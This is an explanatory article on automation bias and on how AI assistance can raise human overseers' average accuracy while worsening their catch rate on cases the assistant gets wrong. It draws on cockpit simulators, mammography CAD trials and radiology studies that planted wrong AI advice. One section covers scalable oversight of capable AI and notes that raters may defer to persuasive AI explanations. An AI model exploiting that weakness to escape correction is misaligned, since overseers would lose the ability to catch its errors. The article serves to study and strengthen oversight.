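# When AI assistance makes human overseers worse on the hardest cases

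## Error profiles, hard cases and the job of an AI-assisted overseer

Many organisations use software to help make decisions but leave the final decision to a person. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has marked suspicious spots, or a judge sees a computed risk score before ruling on bail. Here, the overseer is the person who makes the final decision, and the assistant is the software that supplies prompts, answers, evidence or criticism. Governments rely heavily on this arrangement. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that call for a human overseer, from the European Union's data-protection law to the manuals of American risk-scoring tools. The hope behind these policies is largely that the overseer will catch the software's mistakes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On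 the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, record other hopes too, such as that people judge unusual individual cases better than software does, but they consider reducing risk the main purpose.

An AI assistant can raise an overseer's average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the cases where the assistant fails. Those cases are a large part of the reason for keeping a human overseer, so comparing average accuracy with and without the assistant can be a misleading test of whether it helps.

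An experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's (1998) report to NASA, illustrates the problem. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, where they followed a moving target with a joystick and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid did not announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate.

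The aid raised the average number of correct responses from 83.68 to 88.67. But on the six events the aid did not announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The gain came from the 88 events the aid handled properly, where correct responses rose from 71.85 to 83.03. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, but the unaided group received no instructions, so the two groups can't be compared on this measure.

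Green, citing the published version of this work, warns that automation may change the types of error people make without reducing the total. An *error profile* is how a person's errors are distributed across kinds of cases. Two overseers who each get 80 out of 100 cases right can have very different profiles, and it may matter a great deal which one is on duty.

### Three meanings of "hard"

People often say that assistance hurts on hard cases, but they use "hard" to mean three different things. A *human-hard* case is one that many unaided people get wrong. An *assistant-wrong* case is one the assistant gets wrong, however easy a person might find it. A *low-confidence* case is one on which the assistant reports or shows little confidence in its answer. The three groups overlap less than one might expect.

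Skitka's unannounced events were assistant-wrong and about as far from human-hard as they could be, since unaided students caught 97% of them. (Any response counted as a catch, even a wrong one, so the figure measures noticing more than handling.)

The overlap grows with more demanding material. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets, with questions such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They compared the majority answer of three unaided people with the answer of the AI model Sonnet. The people were wrong on 37.5% of items and the model on 34.7%, but both were wrong on only 22.0%. Only the model was wrong on 12.7%, and only the people were wrong on 15.5%. A three-person vote is a rough measure of what many people get wrong, but it is enough to show that people and models can get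 different items wrong.

Low confidence is also a poor guide to error. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker and ran it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They sampled its verdict on each sentence up to 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of samples that agreed with the most common verdict. That share was 62% or less on 280 sentences, but the fact-checker was still right on 60.5% of them. It was right on 87.7% of the whole set, which implies roughly 236 errors. Only about 111 of these were among the 280 low-confidence sentences, so it made slightly more than half of its errors with higher confidence.

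The sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence were not especially hard for people. Individuals working without help correctly judged 71.3% of those the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong, so they were more often right than wrong even where the AI was both unsure and mistaken.

The differences matter for *routing*, a common plan that sends each case to the person or the AI, depending on who is more likely to be right, usually judged by the AI's confidence. On the fact-checker's figures, a rule that sent people only those 280 sentences would leave about 125 errors that no person saw. The differences also matter for interpreting the evidence. Computer prompts made the best readers of mammograms worse at finding cancers that people find difficult, whereas Jain and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, sort cases by whether the AI was right. Worse performance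 on one of these groups of cases doesn't prove worse performance on another.

### What the average hides

Sorting cases by whether the assistant is right has one great convenience: the overseer's accuracy then splits into two parts that add up exactly.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{overall accuracy} ={}& P(\text{assistant right}) \times \text{accuracy on assistant-right cases} \\
&+ P(\text{assistant wrong}) \times \text{accuracy on assistant-wrong cases}
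\end{aligned}
$$

This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any overseer and any assistant. In an invented example of what it allows, an assistant is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | Cases | Unaided overseer right | Aided overseer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 80 | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| Assistant wrong | 20 | 10 (50%) | 5 (25%) |
| All cases | 100 | 66 | 77 |

The aided overseer gains 16 cases in the first row and loses five in the second. The total rises from 66 to 77, so researchers who measured only the total would report a clear success, even though the overseer now catches half as many of the assistant's errors.

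When the assistant is right 80% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right offsets a loss of four points on the cases it gets wrong. At 95%, the same gain offsets a loss of 19 points, and at 99% it offsets a loss of 99. So as assistants improve, a rise in average accuracy becomes weaker evidence that people still catch the remaining failures. Those failures also become harder to study, because a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about ten of them if the assistant is right 99% of the time. Measuring people's accuracy on them then requires either a very large sample or one deliberately stocked with assistant errors.

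If every error counts equally, the overseer in the table does better with help, scoring 77 rather than 66. The assistant alone would score 80, which weakens the case for keeping the overseer on grounds of accuracy. Help also makes the overseer's objections more reliable. The overseer is right in 10 of 34 disagreements with the assistant when unaided (29%), and in 5 of 13 when aided (38%).

The worry needs a further premise. One is that errors do more harm on cases the assistant gets wrong, as they would if its rare failures were the dangerous ones. Another is that somebody wants to use the human verdict as a check on the assistant, or to combine the two verdicts. Suppose a perfect referee always knew whether to believe the overseer or the assistant. With the unaided overseer, the referee could decide 90 of 100 cases correctly, the 80 that the assistant gets right plus the ten assistant errors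 that the overseer catches. With the aided overseer, the referee could reach at most 85. A real referee would do worse, and no way of combining the aided overseer's verdicts with the assistant's could exceed that limit.

### Relying too much and too little

*Over-reliance*, as Jain and colleagues measured it, means doing worse with the assistant than without it on assistant-wrong cases. The aided overseer in the table gets 15 of the 20 assistant-wrong cases wrong but would have got ten of them wrong anyway, so over-reliance accounts for five. Counting how often people follow bad advice, without comparing their results with unaided work, would overstate the harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), people adopted the AI's wrong suggestions 61% of the time on low-confidence items but did no worse on those items than people without help.

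*Under-reliance* means rejecting the assistant's answer on assistant-right cases. The aided overseer in the table does this eight times out of 80. It gets less attention than over-reliance but can cause more errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports on people who gave an answer first and then saw the AI's. In 21% of all cases the AI correctly contradicted them, and they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% it wrongly contradicted them, and they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They therefore got about 14 cases in every hundred wrong by rejecting correct AI answers, and fewer than three by accepting incorrect ones. People do not always defer to machines, and an assistant they mostly ignore will do little harm or good.

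When people do defer, the usual explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and, in *Automation bias*, described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction despite other evidence against it.

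Experience does not seem to prevent overreliance on automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

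*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training does not prevent it. Skitka's second experiment is slightly more encouraging. Students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, and adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

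Automation bias, a claim about how people attend to evidence, is easily confused with over-reliance, which is a difference between two accuracy figures. An overseer who checks everything carefully can still be persuaded by a wrong explanation and do worse than they would have without it. Overconfidence in the machine is not the full explanation either, since the students in Skitka's first experiment underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

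### Judging systems that outdo their judges

All of this applies when people are judging the work of an AI system. Developers use human judgements of a model's outputs to train and test it, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable AI, uses the example of someone trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. It also describes a hypothetical AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, but if a second AI picks out a few lines that may contain a flaw, a person can read those lines and decide quickly.

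*Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods of this kind, in which people, usually with AI help, judge AI systems whose work they could not judge well alone. DeepMind's researchers prefer *amplified oversight*, because "scalable" can also mean able to handle many cases. The number of cases is a problem too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every step when AI agents carry out long chains of actions, and lists AI-assisted oversight among the ways to cope.

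Shah and colleagues set an ambitious aim for AI-assisted oversight, which is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on them without limit. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the methods have made progress in limited scenarios, but there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using them in production.

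Because the AI can produce a verdict by itself, an overseer makes the result more accurate only by disagreeing with the model and being right. Agreeing with the model leaves the result unchanged, and disagreeing mistakenly makes it worse. There are other reasons to keep people involved, and Shah and colleagues want them there partly so that human values continue to guide the system. But the overseer's whole contribution to accuracy lies in the assistant-wrong row of the table. In Shi and colleagues' data, this was the 12.7% of items that unaided people got right and the model got wrong. With the kinds of help those researchers tried, people corrected the AI's errors less often.

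That row is harder to protect in scalable oversight than it was in the cockpit. The students in the simulator only had to look at gauges they knew were accurate. An overseer of a strong model may have no independent check of that kind, and the assistant may be another copy of the model being judged, with the same gaps in its knowledge. Shah and colleagues themselves name over-reliance as a risk, because a rater who sees an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there.

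## Mammogram prompts that hurt the best readers on difficult cancers

People who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, also have no accurate gauge to consult. A cancer may show as a faint shadow or a few specks of calcium, and proof comes only later, from a biopsy or the next round of screening. The readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans a digitised mammogram and marks areas that look like cancer. Its designers meant these marks, or prompts, to catch lapses of attention, and left the reader to judge whether a marked area was dangerous.

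According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, American regulators require radiologists to interpret the image before they see the CAD prompts. Radiologists must also not dismiss a finding of their own because CAD did not mark it. American clinics used CAD on 5% of digital screening mammograms in 2003 and on 83% in 2012, according to a second review, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

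Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested the CAD system ImageChecker on 50 readers from English screening centres. Each reader judged the films of 180 women twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Routine screening had caught 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, which were found between screening rounds.

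On average, the prompts made no significant difference. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that readers missed 24.7% of cancers without prompts and 24.2% with them, and wrongly recalled 18.3% and 18.2% of the healthy women. Taylor and colleagues also tried a second set of films, chosen to favour CAD, with 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed. The share of cancers caught rose from 78% to 81% with prompts, just short of statistical significance.

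Such averages could arise because the readers ignored the prompts, or because the prompts helped with some cancers and hurt with others. A group at City University London obtained the raw data from the first set of films to find out which.

### Sorting the cancers and the readers

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) is the group's fullest analysis. It gives every cancer a difficulty score, *d*, which is the share of readers who missed it without prompts. A difficult cancer is therefore a human-hard case, regardless of whether CAD marked it. All 50 readers caught the same 18 of the 60 cancers, so those scored 0, and the average difficulty was 0.24.

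They then gave every reader an ability score, *s*, using a measure called Youden's index:

$$
s = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1
$$

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader does not recall. A reader who recalled every woman would catch every cancer but score 0, as would one who recalled women at random. A perfect reader would score 1. Without prompts, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

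Next came two logistic regressions, one fitted to the readings without prompts and one to the readings with them. Each estimates the probability *p* that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*:

$$
\log\frac{p(d,s)}{1-p(d,s)} = \text{a polynomial in rescaled } d \text{ and } s
$$

A stepwise procedure chose the terms of each polynomial, adding one only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. Both models ended up with terms that multiply difficulty by ability, so the effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on who was reading. The estimated impact of the prompts is the difference between the two models:

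$$
\text{impact}(d,s) = p_{\text{prompted}}(d,s) - p_{\text{unprompted}}(d,s)
$$

The researchers plotted the prompts' impact for every combination of cancer difficulty and reader ability. The impact was positive for middling readers on fairly easy cancers and negative for the best readers on harder ones. The researchers used the plot to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then used the raw data to check the two groups that stood out.

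| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less able readers, caught without prompts | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Change with prompts | +1.6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8) | not reported |
| 6 ablest readers, caught without prompts | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Change with prompts | not reported | −14.5 points (95% interval −25.7 to −3.4) |

The less able readers made nearly 2,000 readings of easier cancers, so their gain of 1.6 points means about 32 more correct recalls. The ablest readers made only 89 unprompted readings of difficult cancers, so their loss of 14.5 points means about 13 fewer. The small gain applied to so many more readings that it hid the large loss in the trial's total. Misses fell from 741 to 724 overall, so the two combinations without a reported change must have nearly cancelled out.

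### How solid is the loss?

Six people made all thirteen readings, which is a small sample. The researchers also chose their dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest, so the intervals in the table make the results look more certain than they are. They call the analysis exploratory. According to the model, the prompts did the most harm at an ability of 0.758, a level only one of the 50 readers reached. At that ability, a reader's chance of recalling a cancer of difficulty 0.5 fell from 73.5% to 51.0%.

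Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. The researchers picked the six readers with the best results without prompts, then used the same results as the baseline for measuring the loss. Readers who had been lucky in the unprompted session would look unusually good and probably do worse in the prompted session, even if the prompts had no effect.

Povyakalo and colleagues reply that ability had no significant correlation with the share of cancers readers caught unaided (p = 0.08). This isn't very reassuring, because 0.08 is close to the usual threshold for significance, and a real correlation among 50 readers could easily miss it. If the six readers' whole advantage on difficult cancers had been luck, their rate would have dropped from 40% to about 29%, the rate of the other 44 readers, even if the prompts had no effect. It actually dropped to about 26%, so luck could account for as much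 as 11 of the 14.5 points.

An earlier analysis of the same trial, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), deals with the problem better. The researchers used the readers' paper forms to identify which areas of each film each reader had marked as suspicious. They measured ability and difficulty over both sessions together, so that luck in the unprompted session no longer made the prompts look worse. The best 10–20% of readers still did significantly worse with prompts on cancerous areas of about 50% difficulty. This makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation, but it is not a replication because the readers and films were the same.

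The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the recalls of women with less obvious cancers, the reader recalled the woman because of a harmless area and had overlooked the cancer or thought it less suspicious. This happened equally often with and without prompts, so it can't explain the prompts' effects, but it means the trial's sensitivity figures somewhat overstate how well readers detected cancer.

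In both analyses, the harm to the best readers was greatest on cancers of medium difficulty. Prompts can do large damage only where a good reader has a reasonable chance of being right, and readers usually miss the very hardest cancers even without prompts. For a cancer with a difficulty of 0.92 that CAD had failed to mark, Povyakalo and colleagues' model gives a fairly able reader a 6.8% chance of recalling it without prompts and a 2.9% chance with them. The difference was not significant, and prompts could not have lowered the chance by more than 6.8 percentage points. An experiment that used only the hardest cases might therefore find that assistance does almost no harm.

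### Was it the wrong prompts?

The trial does not show that the best readers did worse because they trusted CAD on cancers it had failed to mark. When Povyakalo and colleagues split the cancers by whether CAD had prompted them correctly, these readers' results did not change significantly in either group. The model's largest loss, from a 70.5% chance of recall to 27.7%, was on correctly prompted cancers, though this estimate is again for a reader with the ability of the single best reader.

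Alberdi and colleagues suggested in 2008 that prompts may distract good readers. They also suggested that readers who have seen many false prompts come to treat a prompt on a doubtful area as a reason to be *less* suspicious of that area. Either would be a different problem from over-reliance.

Across all 50 readers, though, the effect of the prompts depended on whether CAD had marked the cancer. The 2005 analysis compared cancers on which a reader's decision differed between the two sessions. When CAD had missed the cancer, the decision was worse with prompts 89 times and better 73 times. When CAD had marked it, the decision was worse 113 times and better 147 times. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the effect on total errors was small. With prompts, the share of cancers that readers missed rose from 57.1% to 59.4% among those CAD failed to mark and fell from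 14.0% to 12.4% among the others. Neither change was significant on its own.

The paper forms show the same pattern for individual areas of the film. With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call a cancerous area suspicious if it had a correct prompt, and 3.7 points less likely if it did not.

### Cancers that CAD failed to mark

The trial included only about 15 cancers that CAD had failed to mark, too few to study such failures closely. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 films for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The set included 30 cancers, and CAD had failed on 20 of them. Nine of these 20 films had no prompts, and the other 11 had prompts only in the wrong places. Twenty readers from Taylor's trial judged the set with prompts, but they weren't told that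 CAD would do much worse than before.

The readers using CAD caught only 52% of the cancers. CAD could have misled them, or the cancers could have been nearly invisible. So the researchers added an unplanned comparison group of 19 other readers, who judged the same films without prompts and caught 68%.

| What CAD had done | Readers with prompts caught | Readers without prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
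| Marked the cancer (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six experienced readers reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable. Without those six, the gap between the groups narrowed, to 61% against 73%, but remained significant. On the unmarked cancers, the figures were 33% and 54%.

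The main weakness of this comparison is that readers were not randomly assigned to read with or without prompts, because the second experiment was not planned from the start. The group with prompts included more fully qualified radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain its poor results. But it also did worse on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, where prompts should have helped, and it recalled fewer healthy women. This suggests that its members may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone, though neither difference was statistically significant. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves a loss of 16 points on films with no marks and only four on films with misplaced marks. This rough calculation suggests that missing prompts did more harm than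 misplaced ones.

A fairly sensible explanation might be that films without prompts were unusual and usually normal. CAD marked so many harmless areas that about 99 of the 120 healthy women's films in Taylor's trial had at least one false prompt. Researchers working with the City University group saw some readers use the absence of a prompt as evidence against recalling a woman, though readers had been told to use CAD only to direct their attention. Readers also relied on the presence of a prompt. One said of a difficult case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that she would probably recall the woman after seeing it.

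The students in Skitka's experiment, who had an unreliable monitoring aid, apparently missed events because they stopped watching their gauges. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence that mammogram readers likewise searched unmarked films less carefully, though this remains possible. They thought it more plausible that readers noticed something doubtful, saw that CAD had not marked it and felt reassured. But CAD may have left it unmarked for the same reason that readers found it doubtful.

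The readers also didn't seem to realise how badly CAD was doing. Ten of the 20 who used it on the new films filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial. Five found its prompts more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

### When both checks miss the same cancers

Even a reader whom CAD never misled would gain less from it than its average accuracy suggests. CAD helps only when it marks a cancer that the reader would miss, so its benefit depends on how often the two miss the same cancer. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, borrowed a formula for this overlap from engineers who study backup systems.

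Let *h(x)* be the probability that a reader misses the cancer on film *x*, and *c(x)* the probability that CAD does. If the two work separately, the probability that both miss it is *h(x)c(x)*. Averaged over all the films, this becomes

$$
P(\text{both miss}) = \bar{h}\,\bar{c} + \operatorname{cov}(h,c)
$$

where the bars stand for averages. The covariance is positive if the films on which readers tend to fail are also the ones on which CAD tends to fail. It is zero if there is no such tendency, and the chance of a joint miss is then just the two average miss rates multiplied together. Working separately is therefore not enough to make two checks independent overall. Two people who sit the same exam in different rooms will still tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

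Povyakalo and colleagues' figures for easier and difficult cancers are enough to work out an example.

| | Share of cancers | Unaided readers missed | CAD missed | Both missed, working separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 75% | 9.9% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Difficult | 25% | 69.4% | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| All | 100% | 24.7% | 31.7% | 14.0% |

If their misses were independent, a reader and CAD would both miss 7.8% of cancers, the product of the two averages in the bottom row. The true figure is 14.0%, and the covariance accounts for the other 6.2 points. Nearly all the joint misses are on difficult cancers, where CAD failed about as often as the readers did.

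The paper is inconsistent about how many cancers CAD marked correctly. Its breakdown by difficulty implies 41 of the 60, but another table gives 45, which fits the counts of individual readings in the 2005 analysis. With the correct count of 45, readers and CAD would miss the same cancer in 6.2% of readings if their misses were independent. They actually did so in 427 of 2,994 readings (14.3%), and this excess is slightly larger than the count of 41 would give.

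These numbers also limit how much the prompts could have helped. If readers had caught every cancer that CAD marked, as well as all those they found unaided, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. CAD failed to mark more than half of the cancers that readers missed unaided, because the same cancers were difficult for both. The readers' miss rate fell only to 24.2%, so they got almost none of the benefit that was possible.

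A better CAD system would not necessarily help much either. Strigini and colleagues give an invented example in which 90% of cancers are easy, and CAD misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers using it miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making CAD ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer reduces this only to 18.7%, because readers usually catch easy cancers without its help. The same improvement on difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1%, even though only a tenth of cancers are difficult. Alberdi and colleagues therefore suggested in 2005 that designers tune CAD towards the kinds of cancer that people tend to miss, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

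### Other experiments and everyday screening

Not every experiment found that CAD hurt detection of hard cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read old mammograms that included 31 cancers missed at screening. They identified 32.2% of these cancers without CAD and 42.1% with it, but they also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9% rather than 16.9%. The measure *d′* uses both rates to show how well readers distinguish women with cancer from women without it, regardless of how readily they recall women. It comes to about 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so CAD made the radiologists more willing to recall women but hardly better at telling which ones had cancer.

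Some evidence also suggests that skilled readers can benefit from prompts. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compared seven specialist breast radiologists with 13 trainees. With CAD, the specialists' sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% and the trainees' from 75.4% to 78.0%. These averages are evidence against a general rule that prompts help novices and hinder experts, although the very best specialists could still do worse on difficult cancers when using prompts.

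The results from everyday screening are mixed too. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists dismissed 97.4% of CAD's marks, yet the software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, from 41 to 49. The radiologists read each film before seeing the prompts, so the study could count the cancers that CAD added but not any that a radiologist missed because they expected CAD to catch them. Alberdi and colleagues (2008) cite another screening study that linked CAD to less accurate reading, with more false alarms.

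The largest comparison is *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015). It covered 271 radiologists at 66 American facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that they read 495,818 mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 without it, and that neither sensitivity nor specificity differed. Radiologists using CAD did find more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts.

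This is strong evidence that CAD of this generation, which predates today's deep-learning tools, did little for the average patient, but much weaker evidence that it didn't change the kinds of errors readers made. Taylor's trial also found no average difference, and the gains and losses appeared only when researchers separated the cancers and the readers into groups.

If unrequested prompts, and their absence, are part of the problem, one remedy is to hide prompts until the reader asks for them. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues tested a system that did this in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*. Readers searched the image themselves and clicked on any area they wondered about. If CAD had also picked out that area, its mark appeared with a score for how suspicious the area was. The system could therefore help readers judge areas they had noticed, but not find ones they had overlooked.

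*Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, in AuntMinnieEurope, describes a study by Hupse and colleagues in which nine screening radiologists and three trainees read 200 cases, 80 of them cancers. The researchers scored the readers on finding cancers in the right place with few false alarms. The average score rose significantly, from 0.57 without help to 0.62 when readers could click on an area to see the computer's marks, whereas ordinary prompts made no difference. Most readers clicked on only a few areas and so saw fewer false marks, which might explain part of the gain. The scores are averages over all readers and cancers, so they don't show whether the best readers kept their advantage on the difficult cancers.

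## Doctors given wrong AI advice

The older CAD software only marked suspicious areas, but many newer tools give a verdict on the whole image, which a doctor could copy. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the verdict is wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale doctors use to describe findings and decide on next steps. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, but the researchers had planted the wrong suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

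| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Nearly 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Over the 40 mammograms, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for the least experienced radiologists and 71% for the most experienced. Copying every AI suggestion would have scored 70%. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the least experienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two.

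The study had no unaided condition, so it can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The 60-point drop among the least experienced doctors combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The study also doesn't prove that experience reduced the harm. If the most experienced doctors would have got 80% of those 12 mammograms right without help, and the least experienced 50%, then the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 35 points in the most experienced group and only 30 in the least experienced.

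The effect may not be specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar damage whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

A later experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms while the researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the altered ones 36.1% of the time. When they read the mammogram first, they still switched from a correct answer to the altered recommendation in 33.9% of cases. Reading the image first, as American rules for CAD require, therefore gave them very little protection.

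Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates to about 17%. This may overstate how much heatmaps help, because the heatmap sessions seem to have come last, when the readers were more practiced. Also, if the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they would sometimes have contradicted the altered recommendation and shown readers that it was wrong, whereas a real mistake would come with a heatmap that supported it.

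In both experiments the advice was wrong about 30% of the time, far more often than in clinical use. This raises the total number of errors, but not necessarily the chance that a reader follows a given piece of wrong advice, because people who rarely see the software fail have less reason to be suspicious when it does.

### False alarms and experience

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used real false alarms from a commercial AI program. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, on 20 scans. Each read every scan once with the program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a looping blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

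The three trainees rated these features as certainly harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the program and in seven with it. The number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from nine to 21 when they used it. Three fully qualified radiologists gave 18 such ratings without the program and 14 with it, which was not a significant change. Three specialists in brain imaging gave 19 both times.

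The program's false alarms misled the trainees, but the trainees also gained the most from it. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the specialists already found 94% without it. If the trainees had not had the program, the additional aneurysms they missed would have outnumbered the false alarms they avoided.

The specialists' resistance is encouraging, but three people are too few to establish much. More importantly, the researchers selected scans for the program's false alarms and correct detections, so the study did not test what happens when the program misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed its makers had tuned it to miss very little and showed little concern about what it might overlook.

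### When the software marks nothing

One possible reason people miss unmarked cancers is that bright marks elsewhere on the image draw their eyes away. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) avoided this distraction by replacing the marks with a text message beside the mammogram. Its 152 participants, who were not doctors, learned to recognise a cancer and then searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. The messages flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images.

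Across four versions of the experiment, participants missed more of the cancers without a warning than of those with one. The gap was wider when unflagged images carried a message such as "Cancer Absent" than when they carried none. The version with the fewest misses overall displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. But in one version participants missed more of the flagged cancers, and the researchers could not explain why.

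Patterson and Kunar call the gap over-reliance, but they had no unaided group, so they did not measure the same over-reliance as Jain and colleagues. Some of the gap also reflects sensible judgment. A flagged image had an 18% chance of containing a cancer and an unflagged one 5%, compared with 10% overall. Someone who becomes more reluctant to report cancer on unflagged images is using real information, even though they will miss more of the ten cancers in those images.

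The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The researchers chose many cases on which the system had actually failed.

| | Median result without AI | Median result with AI |
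|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI failed to detect: share caught | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women the AI wrongly flagged: share cleared | 21% | 39% |

These experienced readers did much worse on cancers the AI had missed, and better on its false alarms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial that took this to mean experts judge false alarms well but can still be misled when the AI misses a finding.

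That may give the readers too much credit, because both changes could come from recalling fewer women in the second round. The system put a prompt on any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal mammogram with prompts scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case they were also deferring to the AI when they raised fewer false alarms.

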